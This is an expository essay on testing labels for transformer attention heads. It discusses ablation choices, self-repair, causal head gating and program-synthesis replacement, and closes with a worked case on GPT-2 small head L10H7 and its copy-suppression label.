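
Even the result for capitals supports a claim only about the 75 heads as a group. Only 31 heads in Pythia 12B pass the threshold for this relation, so at least 44 of the heads removed would not get the label. With 32 country–capital pairs, a head could enter the ranking by getting one right. If the model relied on only a dozen of the 75 heads for this task, removing all 75 would still have reduced accuracy to zero.

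Removing a single head often makes little difference, so it is hard to test heads one at a time. According to the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), an early study removed each of BERT's 144 heads in turn and found that most contributed very little. One could instead remove the whole set and restore one head at a time. If restoring a head with the label brings back correct capitals more often than restoring one without it, that is evidence about the individual head.

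A large effect from removing one head wouldn't confirm its label either, because the head's function could be several steps away from the task. Four of Huang's five heads are in the first two layers, and the five don't include 5.1 or 5.5, the induction heads that Kissane and colleagues compared. The task may depend on the early heads because they prepare information that the induction heads need.

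The effect of removing a head can also depend on the position where it is removed. Elhelo and Geva zeroed each head only at the last position of the prompt, which is "is" in "The capital of France is". A head that writes "Paris" at the position of "France" would keep working, and a later head could copy the result to the last position. This might explain the pronoun result, since that prompt ends with an arrow after the noun. The dynamic scores come from the source token's own position, so a head could do well on them and badly in the removal test because of where it acts.

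### Zero and mean ablation

The simplest way to remove a head is zero ablation, which replaces its output with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation replaces the output with the head's average output over some reference text. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting the output into two parts:

$$\mathbf{y}(x) = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \boldsymbol{\delta}(x)$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average and $\boldsymbol{\delta}(x)$ is the part that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\boldsymbol{\delta}(x)$.

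Whether a head is zeroed or replaced with its average matters if it mostly adds a constant. Later layers come to depend on that constant, so zeroing the head can do a lot of damage even if its output barely varies with the input. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) replaced the first-layer heads of a small model with their averages, and mean squared error rose only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, so these heads contributed little that depended on the input. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) adds that zeroing even an irrelevant head can push relevant later components into states that don't normally occur.

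Mean ablation seems to suit a token-pair label better, because a label like "maps countries to capitals" is a claim about $\boldsymbol{\delta}$. But the result depends on the reference text. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" and 1 to that of "Cairo" when it reads "France", and the reverse when it reads "Egypt". If the reference text consists of these two prompts, the head adds 2 to each logit on average. Mean ablation then removes the head's preference for the right capital but leaves its general promotion of capitals. If the reference text rarely mentioned countries, mean ablation would remove both effects. Comparing the results from the two reference texts would help catch a head that promotes capitals indiscriminately, as shuffling the pairs does.

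Zero and mean ablation sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads from Llama-3.1 8B that it had identified as important for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, compared with about 6% for five random heads. But in preliminary tests, *Thinking Sparks!* found that mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads, so it used zero ablation. Running both takes little extra work and shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice.

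A more basic risk is removing something other than the head. GPT-2's code joins the outputs of a layer's heads end to end and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Zeroing a head's slice removes the head only if it is done before this multiplication, because afterwards the same slice contains a mixture of all the heads' outputs. Huang found existing code that zeroed the slice afterwards, and compared it with the correct method on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

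### Compensation by later components

A head can also appear unimportant because later parts of the model make up for its absence. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing a whole attention layer caused another to compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for individual heads on general text.

They compare the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is the amount the head itself adds to that logit:

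$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The experiments replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

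Part of this repair comes from the final layer norm rather than from one head taking over from another. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream vector shorter, so the layer norm scales up everything that remains, including other components' support for the correct token. Rushing and Nanda attribute roughly 30% of the repair to this effect, though they call the figure imprecise.

Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit, which causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This small drop is arguably the more accurate measure, because the head's net contribution was only 0.3.

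Zero ablation makes the layer-norm effect worse. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. When they zeroed the head, layer norm enlarged the remaining logits on all of these tokens, compared with 91% when they substituted the head's output from unrelated text. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the layer norm's scale fixed.

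Other heads can compensate for a removed one, so a small drop after removing one head is weak evidence against its label. Removing a group of heads partly solves this problem, but only if the group includes the heads that could replace one another, and a relation score could miss some of them.

### Roles that depend on other heads

If heads can replace one another, a head's importance depends on which others are active. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) measured this directly. It multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and trains the gates to maximize the model's performance on a task while the model's weights stay fixed.

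A gate near 1 could mean that the head helps or that it makes no difference. To separate these cases, they train the gates twice from the same starting point, once with slight pressure towards 1 and once towards 0. A head that stays on both times is *facilitating*, one that stays off both times is *interfering*, and one that follows the pressure is *irrelevant*.

They repeated this with ten random seeds for each of three tasks in four Llama 3 models. These are the percentages of heads for Llama-3.2 1B:

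| Task | Facilitating in all ten runs | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.2% | 72.1% | 57.2% |
| Common sense | 3.9% | 56.6% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics | 38.3% | 81.1% | 26.0% |

For syntax, the last two columns add up to 129%, so at least 29% of the heads facilitated the task in one run and interfered with it in another. A head can only rarely do both in the same run, because its two gates would have to move against the pressure. The runs differed in which other heads the gates had left on, while the task and these heads' weights stayed the same.

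The contrast between "all ten" and "at least one" somewhat exaggerates the instability, because one unusual run can move a head out of the first group or into the second. Mathematics also has a sizeable group of heads with a stable role. Still, saying "this head helps with syntax" is often incomplete without specifying the state of the other heads. A claim that the model needs a head depends on the other heads in a way that a label for what the head writes does not, because $W_{VO}$ is fixed.

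Nam and colleagues point out that the gates show which heads matter but not what they compute, and they offer a version that narrows this down. In Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, they trained gates to make the model fail simple word tasks when the prompt gives examples but still do them when it gives an instruction. They then tested the gates on a task left out of the training. Accuracy with examples fell to zero for every task tested this way. With instructions, it remained high for country to capital but fell from 98% to 21% for singular to plural. Heads that infer a task from examples therefore seem to be at least partly separate from heads that carry it out. This makes it more plausible that some of the comparative heads in Pythia 12B just read the prompt's format. Repeating a removal test with a differently worded prompt would be a useful check.

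### Replacing attention with a program

Removing a head tests whether a model needs it, while replacing it can test whether a description of the head is good enough to take its place. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) replaced heads with short Python programs that use only the text to predict where a head attends.

They recorded attention patterns on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and kept the top 2.5% of attention weights. They listed these as token pairs in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens and asked Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, to write a function that takes a sentence and returns a full attention matrix. The function could use standard tools for analysing grammar. After scoring it, they showed Claude the function's best and worst predictions and let it revise the function once.

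In the published excerpt from one prompt, nearly every listed token attends to itself in head 0.1 of GPT-2 small. This head is one of the published duplicate-token heads, but a sentence with few repeated tokens can't show that behaviour. The behaviours the explainer can identify therefore depend heavily on the examples it receives.

Hayes and colleagues score a program by how much its matrix $\hat{A}$ overlaps with the real one:

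$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,\hat{A}) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}$$

For example, if a head divides its attention 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 among three tokens and the program puts all of it on the first, the overlap is 0.6/1.4, or 0.43. Since each row adds up to one, the overlap is $m/(2-m)$, where $m$ is the share of attention that the program puts in the right place. An overlap of 0.69 therefore means the program puts about 82% of the attention in the right place.

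The procedure produced one program for each head in four models, or 1,664 in total, for about $150. Hayes and colleagues then chose the best program for each head from all those written for the same model. The mean overlap was 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% for Llama-3.2 3B. Their appendix gives lower means for the first two, 61% and 67%, without explaining the difference. BERT, which can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, was harder to fit.

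These scores are less impressive for heads with a strong attention sink. A program that always attends to the first token would score 0.69 on any head that puts 82% of its attention there, and such programs are the best fit for a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads. The study compares its programs with random and uniform attention, but a first-token program would have been a stronger baseline.

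### Controls for replacement

Hayes and colleagues next replaced the real attention with the programs' matrices while the model was running, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16%, meaning the model gave the correct token about 14% less probability on average.

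In one control, Hayes and colleagues gave each head a program from a different category, such as a grammatical program for a head that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by over 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads replaced. Many of these heads probably attend mostly to sinks. A program from the wrong category would make them attend to and copy real content, which in Oskin's tests did more harm than silencing the head. The control may therefore mostly show that disrupting sink attention is harmful. The categories also overlap, and Hayes and colleagues report that the categories failed the researchers' own test for being distinct.

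Zeroing the same heads is a more demanding comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.2 3B, replacing heads with programs did less damage than zeroing them at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or zeroed, so the small increase in perplexity up to that point is almost no evidence of the programs' quality.

The results on question answering need the same caution. The models kept most of their accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks with 30–40% of heads replaced with programs. But deleting the heads gave nearly the same accuracy as replacing them, up to about half of the heads in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. The evidence for the programs comes from replacements beyond those points, where deleting heads lowers accuracy more than replacing them does.

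### Programs written for other heads

The finding most relevant to labels is that the best program for a head was almost never the one written for it.

| Model | Heads best fitted by another head's program | Expected if programs were assigned at random | Mean overlap, own program | Mean overlap, best program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 95.8% | 99.3% | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.28 | 0.67 |

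Hayes and colleagues take this to mean that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. The programs may instead have been poor explanations of the heads they were written for.

The first two columns of numbers are less informative than they seem. In GPT-2, with 144 programs to choose from, a head's own program would fit it best one time in 144 by chance. The head's own program fit best for about six heads, compared with one expected by chance. If the heads were independent, chance would produce that result less than once in a thousand times, so the programs contain some information about their particular heads. In TinyLlama, the head's own program fit best for one head out of 704, the number expected by chance.

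The overlap scores are more informative. If the programs were interchangeable, a head's own program would score almost as well as the best one. In TinyLlama it scores far worse, with an average of about 44% of attention in the right place, compared with 80% for the best program. Choosing the highest of 704 scores would produce some improvement by luck, but probably not one this large. In GPT-2 the difference is smaller, with averages of 63% and 76%.

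Both explanations therefore seem partly right. A few general programs fit many heads, probably because many heads have similar patterns dominated by the first token. The explainer also often failed to find such a program when given a single head, especially in TinyLlama. A table comparing every program with every head would show how much each explanation contributes, since one could check whether a head's own program at least beats the average program written for another head.

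The same check would be useful for token-pair labels. One could score each label against the tables of all the heads in a model and see where the head it describes ranks. A label that fits hundreds of other tables equally well may be true, but it doesn't distinguish the head from those others.

The experiment by Hayes and colleagues would not test an OV label even if the program were perfect. They replace the attention matrix $A$ but keep the head's original $W_{VO}$, so the head still writes the same output for a given input vector. The experiment can therefore support the label "attends to the first token" but not "maps countries to capitals". Testing the second label by replacement would require keeping the head's attention and removing everything from its output except the mapping the label describes.

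## A worked case from table to tested claim

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, also written L10H7, has had two labels. The first came from one narrow task. The second covers ordinary text, and the researchers who proposed it tested it by deleting everything in the head that the label doesn't describe.

### A label from one task

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They generated sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names, and the model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated name 99.3% of the time.

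They used path patching to find the heads that act directly on the answer. They ran the model on a sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names. In the first run, they then replaced one head's output with its output from the second, but only along the head's direct route to the logits, and kept every other head's output fixed. For three heads, the swap weakened the model's preference for the right name, so these heads, which they called name movers, normally support it. For L10H7 and L11H10, the swap strengthened that preference, so these two normally work against the right name.

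Wang and colleagues also checked the weights with what amounts to an OV table for names, starting from each name's vector after the first MLP. The name was among the five lowest-scoring tokens in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head. They called the two heads "negative name movers" and speculated that they help the model hedge to avoid high loss when it is wrong.

The label fits everything they tested, but they tested only sentences about people's names. The label also doesn't easily explain why L10H7 stopped opposing the right name and slightly favoured it when they removed the three name movers. Later, Elhelo and Geva found that each of the five name heads also implements many other relations, which suggests that these heads handle more than names.

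### A broader hypothesis

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, proposed that L10H7 has one main function, which they call copy suppression. If earlier parts of the model predict a token that already appears in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit, whether or not the token is a name.

In the paper's example, the text is "All's fair in love and", and earlier layers predict "love" again. The query token is "and", and the source and target tokens are both "love", but the target has a negative score. Making "love" less likely lets the correct word, "war", rank above it.

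The same account applies to the name task. The name movers predict "Mary", so L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers that prediction. To test this, McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' input to L10H7 with activations from sentences with unrelated names. The head's attention to the two names then differed by only 0.08. This explains why the head stops opposing the right name when the name movers are gone, but not why it begins to favour that name.

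The next test covered the predictions on OpenWebText that L10H7 improves most. The top 5% account for half of the head's total benefit to the model. In 80% of a sample of these, a token from the text was among the model's ten strongest predictions before the head, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most. This is good evidence that the behaviour is common where the head is useful. The sample leaves out the cases where the head makes the prediction worse, which are almost as common as those where it helps.

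### The OV table

For the source side of the OV table, McDougall and colleagues used the output of the first MLP and left out the raw embedding, because later layers seem to identify tokens from the MLP's output. When they subtracted the raw embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP, the model's average loss (its prediction error) on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

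If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, the lowest entries in the table should be on the diagonal. For 84.70% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself is among the ten that the head lowers most when attending to it. By chance, this would happen for about 0.02% of tokens. The clearest exceptions are function words such as "of", "that" and "their".

The pattern also appears in real text. The source token was among the ten most suppressed tokens in 78.24% of all position pairs in OpenWebText where the head's attention was above 10%.

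In 42% of the pairs, the source token was in the bottom ten but wasn't the lowest. In nine out of ten of these cases, the lowest token was a close variant of it, with a different ending, capitalization or leading space. For example, the head attended to "prisons" and lowered "prison" the most. If the 42% and the 78.24% are shares of the same set of pairs, the source token was the lowest in only about 36%. It is therefore more accurate to say that the OV side lowers the attended token and its close variants than that it lowers the attended token alone.

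### The QK table

An ordinary QK table has token embeddings on both sides. Copy suppression requires a different query side, because the head is supposed to respond to the token that the model is about to predict, rather than the one at the current position. McDougall and colleagues therefore used unembedding vectors for the queries and the first MLP's output for the keys:

$$M_{QK} = U^{T}\,W_{QK}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(E)^{T}$$

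Each row now corresponds to a predicted token, and each column to a token in the text. In 95.72% of rows, the largest entry is on the diagonal, which means that a prediction of "love" attends more to "love" than to any other token in the vocabulary.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a head that just looks for earlier copies of the current token could produce a similar diagonal. A control tested this simpler explanation by using the first MLP's output on both sides. The diagonal then stood out much less for L10H7, while a known duplicate-token head showed the opposite pattern. This supports the claim that L10H7 responds to predictions, at least in this simplified setting.

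Copy suppression may also explain why L10H7 scores high as an induction head. In a repeated sequence, earlier heads predict the token that came next the first time. L10H7 would then attend to that token, as an induction head does, but lower its logit instead of copying it. On repeated random tokens, L10H7 lowers that token's logit more strongly than any other head in the model.

### Deleting everything except the labelled function

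The two tables describe the weights under ideal conditions. To find out how much of the head's work on ordinary text the label covers, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that keeps only copy suppression:

1. Split the head's output at each query position $i$ into one vector per source position, $\mathbf{r}_{ij} = A_{ij}\,x_j W_{VO}$.
2. Multiply the residual stream just before the head by the unembedding matrix, a technique called the logit lens, to see what the model predicts so far. Keep the vectors from the 5% of source tokens that it predicts most strongly, and replace the rest with averages.
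3. From each remaining vector, keep only the part that lies along the unembedding vector of its own source token, and only if that part lowers the token's logit.

At "and" in the example, the ablation keeps the head's suppression of "love" that comes from attending to "love". If the head also promoted some other word by attending to "fair", the ablation would remove that effect.

They measured the damage with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. $D_{\text{label}}$ is the average divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions under this ablation. $D_{\text{mean}}$ is the same average when they replace all of the head's direct effect on the logits with its mean. The share of the effect explained is

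$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{label}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}$$

| What the ablation restricts | Effect explained on OpenWebText |
|---|---|
| Only which source tokens count (step 2) | 95.2% |
| Only what the head writes (step 3) | 81.1% |
| Both | 76.9% |

Most of the missing 23.1% comes from the third step. The head therefore writes a fair amount that doesn't directly suppress the source token, though some of this probably suppresses close variants. The label works best in the 1% of cases where removing the head changes the predictions most, where the ablation keeps 88.1% of the effect.

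### How to interpret the 76.9%

McDougall and colleagues conclude that copy suppression is "at least 76.9%" of the head's role. This is generous, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. If an ablation kept exactly half of a head's effect on every logit, the divergence would be about a quarter of the baseline, and the formula would give 75%. A score of 76.9% could therefore come from an ablation that loses almost half of the effect, since $\sqrt{0.231} \approx 0.48$.

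Their other measures are consistent with this. The ablation preserves 82% of the head's average benefit to the loss, but only 45% when they count the size of each change regardless of direction. They attribute the lower figure to the many cases where the head isn't very useful. They also note that KL divergence gives little weight to tokens that were already unlikely. The squaring probably contributes too.

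A second problem is that the ablation also scores fairly well on heads without the label. McDougall and colleagues ran it on every head in the last three layers, along with a version that keeps positive as well as negative effects. L10H7 scored highest, but many others scored above 50%. L10H7's score should therefore be compared with theirs rather than with zero. The comparison still favours the label, but by a smaller margin than 76.9%.

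The test's score may also be too high because of how the ablation was developed. In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post about the project, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing describe running a version on OpenWebText, looking for failures that seemed to be copy suppression, adjusting the ablation to capture them, and repeating the process. This is how they discovered the suppression of close variants, but adjusting a test on examples can also raise its score on similar examples. Running the final version on a different kind of text would show whether that happened here.

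### What the head responds to

The largest gap is in the explanation of when the head attends. Step 2 of the ablation is a loose filter. In a text of 1,000 tokens, it keeps about 50 source tokens, and the head's real attention weights still determine how much each one counts. The 95.2% therefore shows that the head acts mostly on tokens the model already predicts, but not that the prediction determines how strongly the head attends.

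McDougall and colleagues tested that directly. They recomputed the attention to each token using only the part of the residual stream along that token's unembedding vector, and left the head's OV side unchanged. This preserved 25% of the head's effect. When they included close variants and learned two correction numbers for every token in the vocabulary, the figure rose to 61%. That version has about 100,000 fitted numbers, so it is a much less compact explanation than the label.

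Something else in the residual stream must therefore influence the head's attention, and the researchers don't know what it represents. It doesn't seem to be a separate function. When removing the prediction's direction reduced the head's attention a lot, removing everything else usually did too. The name movers also write both the prediction's direction and the rest. In most of the worst failures of the 61% version, the head attended most to a capitalized word, and the researchers think their method missed cases of copy suppression.

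McDougall and colleagues report that they long believed the unembedding direction was the main input, because all their experiments until then had suggested it. Only the recomputed attention showed otherwise. The QK table had the same weakness as the earlier experiments. Its clean diagonal in 95.72% of rows shows what the head would do if its query were a pure prediction, but real queries contain much more.

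The 76.9% also leaves out L10H7's indirect effects through later layers. These are smaller than the direct effect, and up to half of them run through L11H10, which also performs copy suppression. If L10H7 has already lowered a token's logit, L11H10 has less to suppress.

### Evidence from other models

McDougall and colleagues repeated the QK test on every head in GPT-2 medium. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that most oppose the right answer on the name task. The researchers found weaker examples in Pythia, but no example as clear as L10H7 in larger models, so the detailed account may not transfer even if the general behaviour does.

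A similar pair of tables can also come from a different mechanism. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found heads that look like copy suppressors in small models trained to sort lists. In GPT-2, the suppressing heads come after the copying heads and can read their output. In the sorting models, the two kinds of head work in parallel, so the suppressing head can't be responding to the copying head's prediction. It seems to make small adjustments to the copying head's result.

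The label "promotes facts" may be too narrow in the same way as "negative name mover". Some heads appear to promote facts when the text contradicts what a model has learned. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher) reports that they do this through general copy suppression, and that strengthening them can also suppress correct facts. But it also reports that heads in larger models are more specialized by subject, so one general label may fit them less well.

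*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) followed the name task through the training of Pythia models. Early on, the 160M model chose the right name only 31.7% of the time, partly because some heads were already copying the repeated name. At that point, the head that most suppresses the repeated name in the finished model gave it less than 1% of its attention and did almost nothing to suppress it. Transplanting the head's final weights into the early model produced 35–68% of the eventual improvement, depending on model size.

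This bears on why such heads form. McDougall and colleagues had suggested that they might correct naive copying by earlier heads, reduce overconfidence, or offset a tendency to repeat the current token in models that share one matrix for embedding and unembedding. In Pythia, the copying came first, which fits the first idea but doesn't prove it. Pythia has separate matrices, so the third idea can't be the whole explanation. The Pythia head lowers the wrong name's score, while L10H7 lowers the right one's, so the two aren't direct counterparts. The result does show that a label that is true of a finished model can be false of it earlier in training.

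Dahiya and Blondin also chose their copying heads on one set of prompts, fixed the choice, and measured the effect on names and templates they had held out. The same precaution would have made the 76.9% more convincing.

### A record for reporting a label

People can leave out the conditions behind a number when they repeat it. For example, McDougall and colleagues write in their post that copy suppression explains 76.9% of the behaviour of both L10H7 and L11H10, although the paper gives that figure only for L10H7. Recording each number with its head, inputs and test makes such slips easier to notice. The table below does this for both of L10H7's labels.

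| | "Negative name mover" | "Copy suppression" |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Attends to a name and lowers its logit | Attends to an earlier token that the model already predicts and lowers its logit |
| Model | GPT-2 small, fully trained | GPT-2 small, fully trained |
| Inputs | Sentences from 15 templates with two names | OpenWebText |
| Evidence from the OV weights | Name among the 5 lowest tokens in 98% of cases (average head: 12%) | Token among the 10 lowest for 84.70% of the vocabulary |
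| Evidence from the QK weights | None | Predicted token attends most to itself for 95.72% of the vocabulary |
| Main test | Swapping the head's direct effect makes the model prefer the right name more | Keeping only the labelled function preserves 76.9% of the direct effect, measured by KL divergence |
| Other measures and comparisons | Three name movers show the opposite effect | 82% of the average benefit to the loss, 45% of absolute changes in loss; many other late heads score above 50% |
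| Remainder | Ordinary text untested; the head favours the right name once the name movers are gone | 23.1% of the direct effect, all indirect effects, and most of what sets the strength of attention (prediction alone preserves 25%) |
| Other models | Not established | Similar heads in GPT-2 medium, weaker ones in Pythia, none as clean in larger models |
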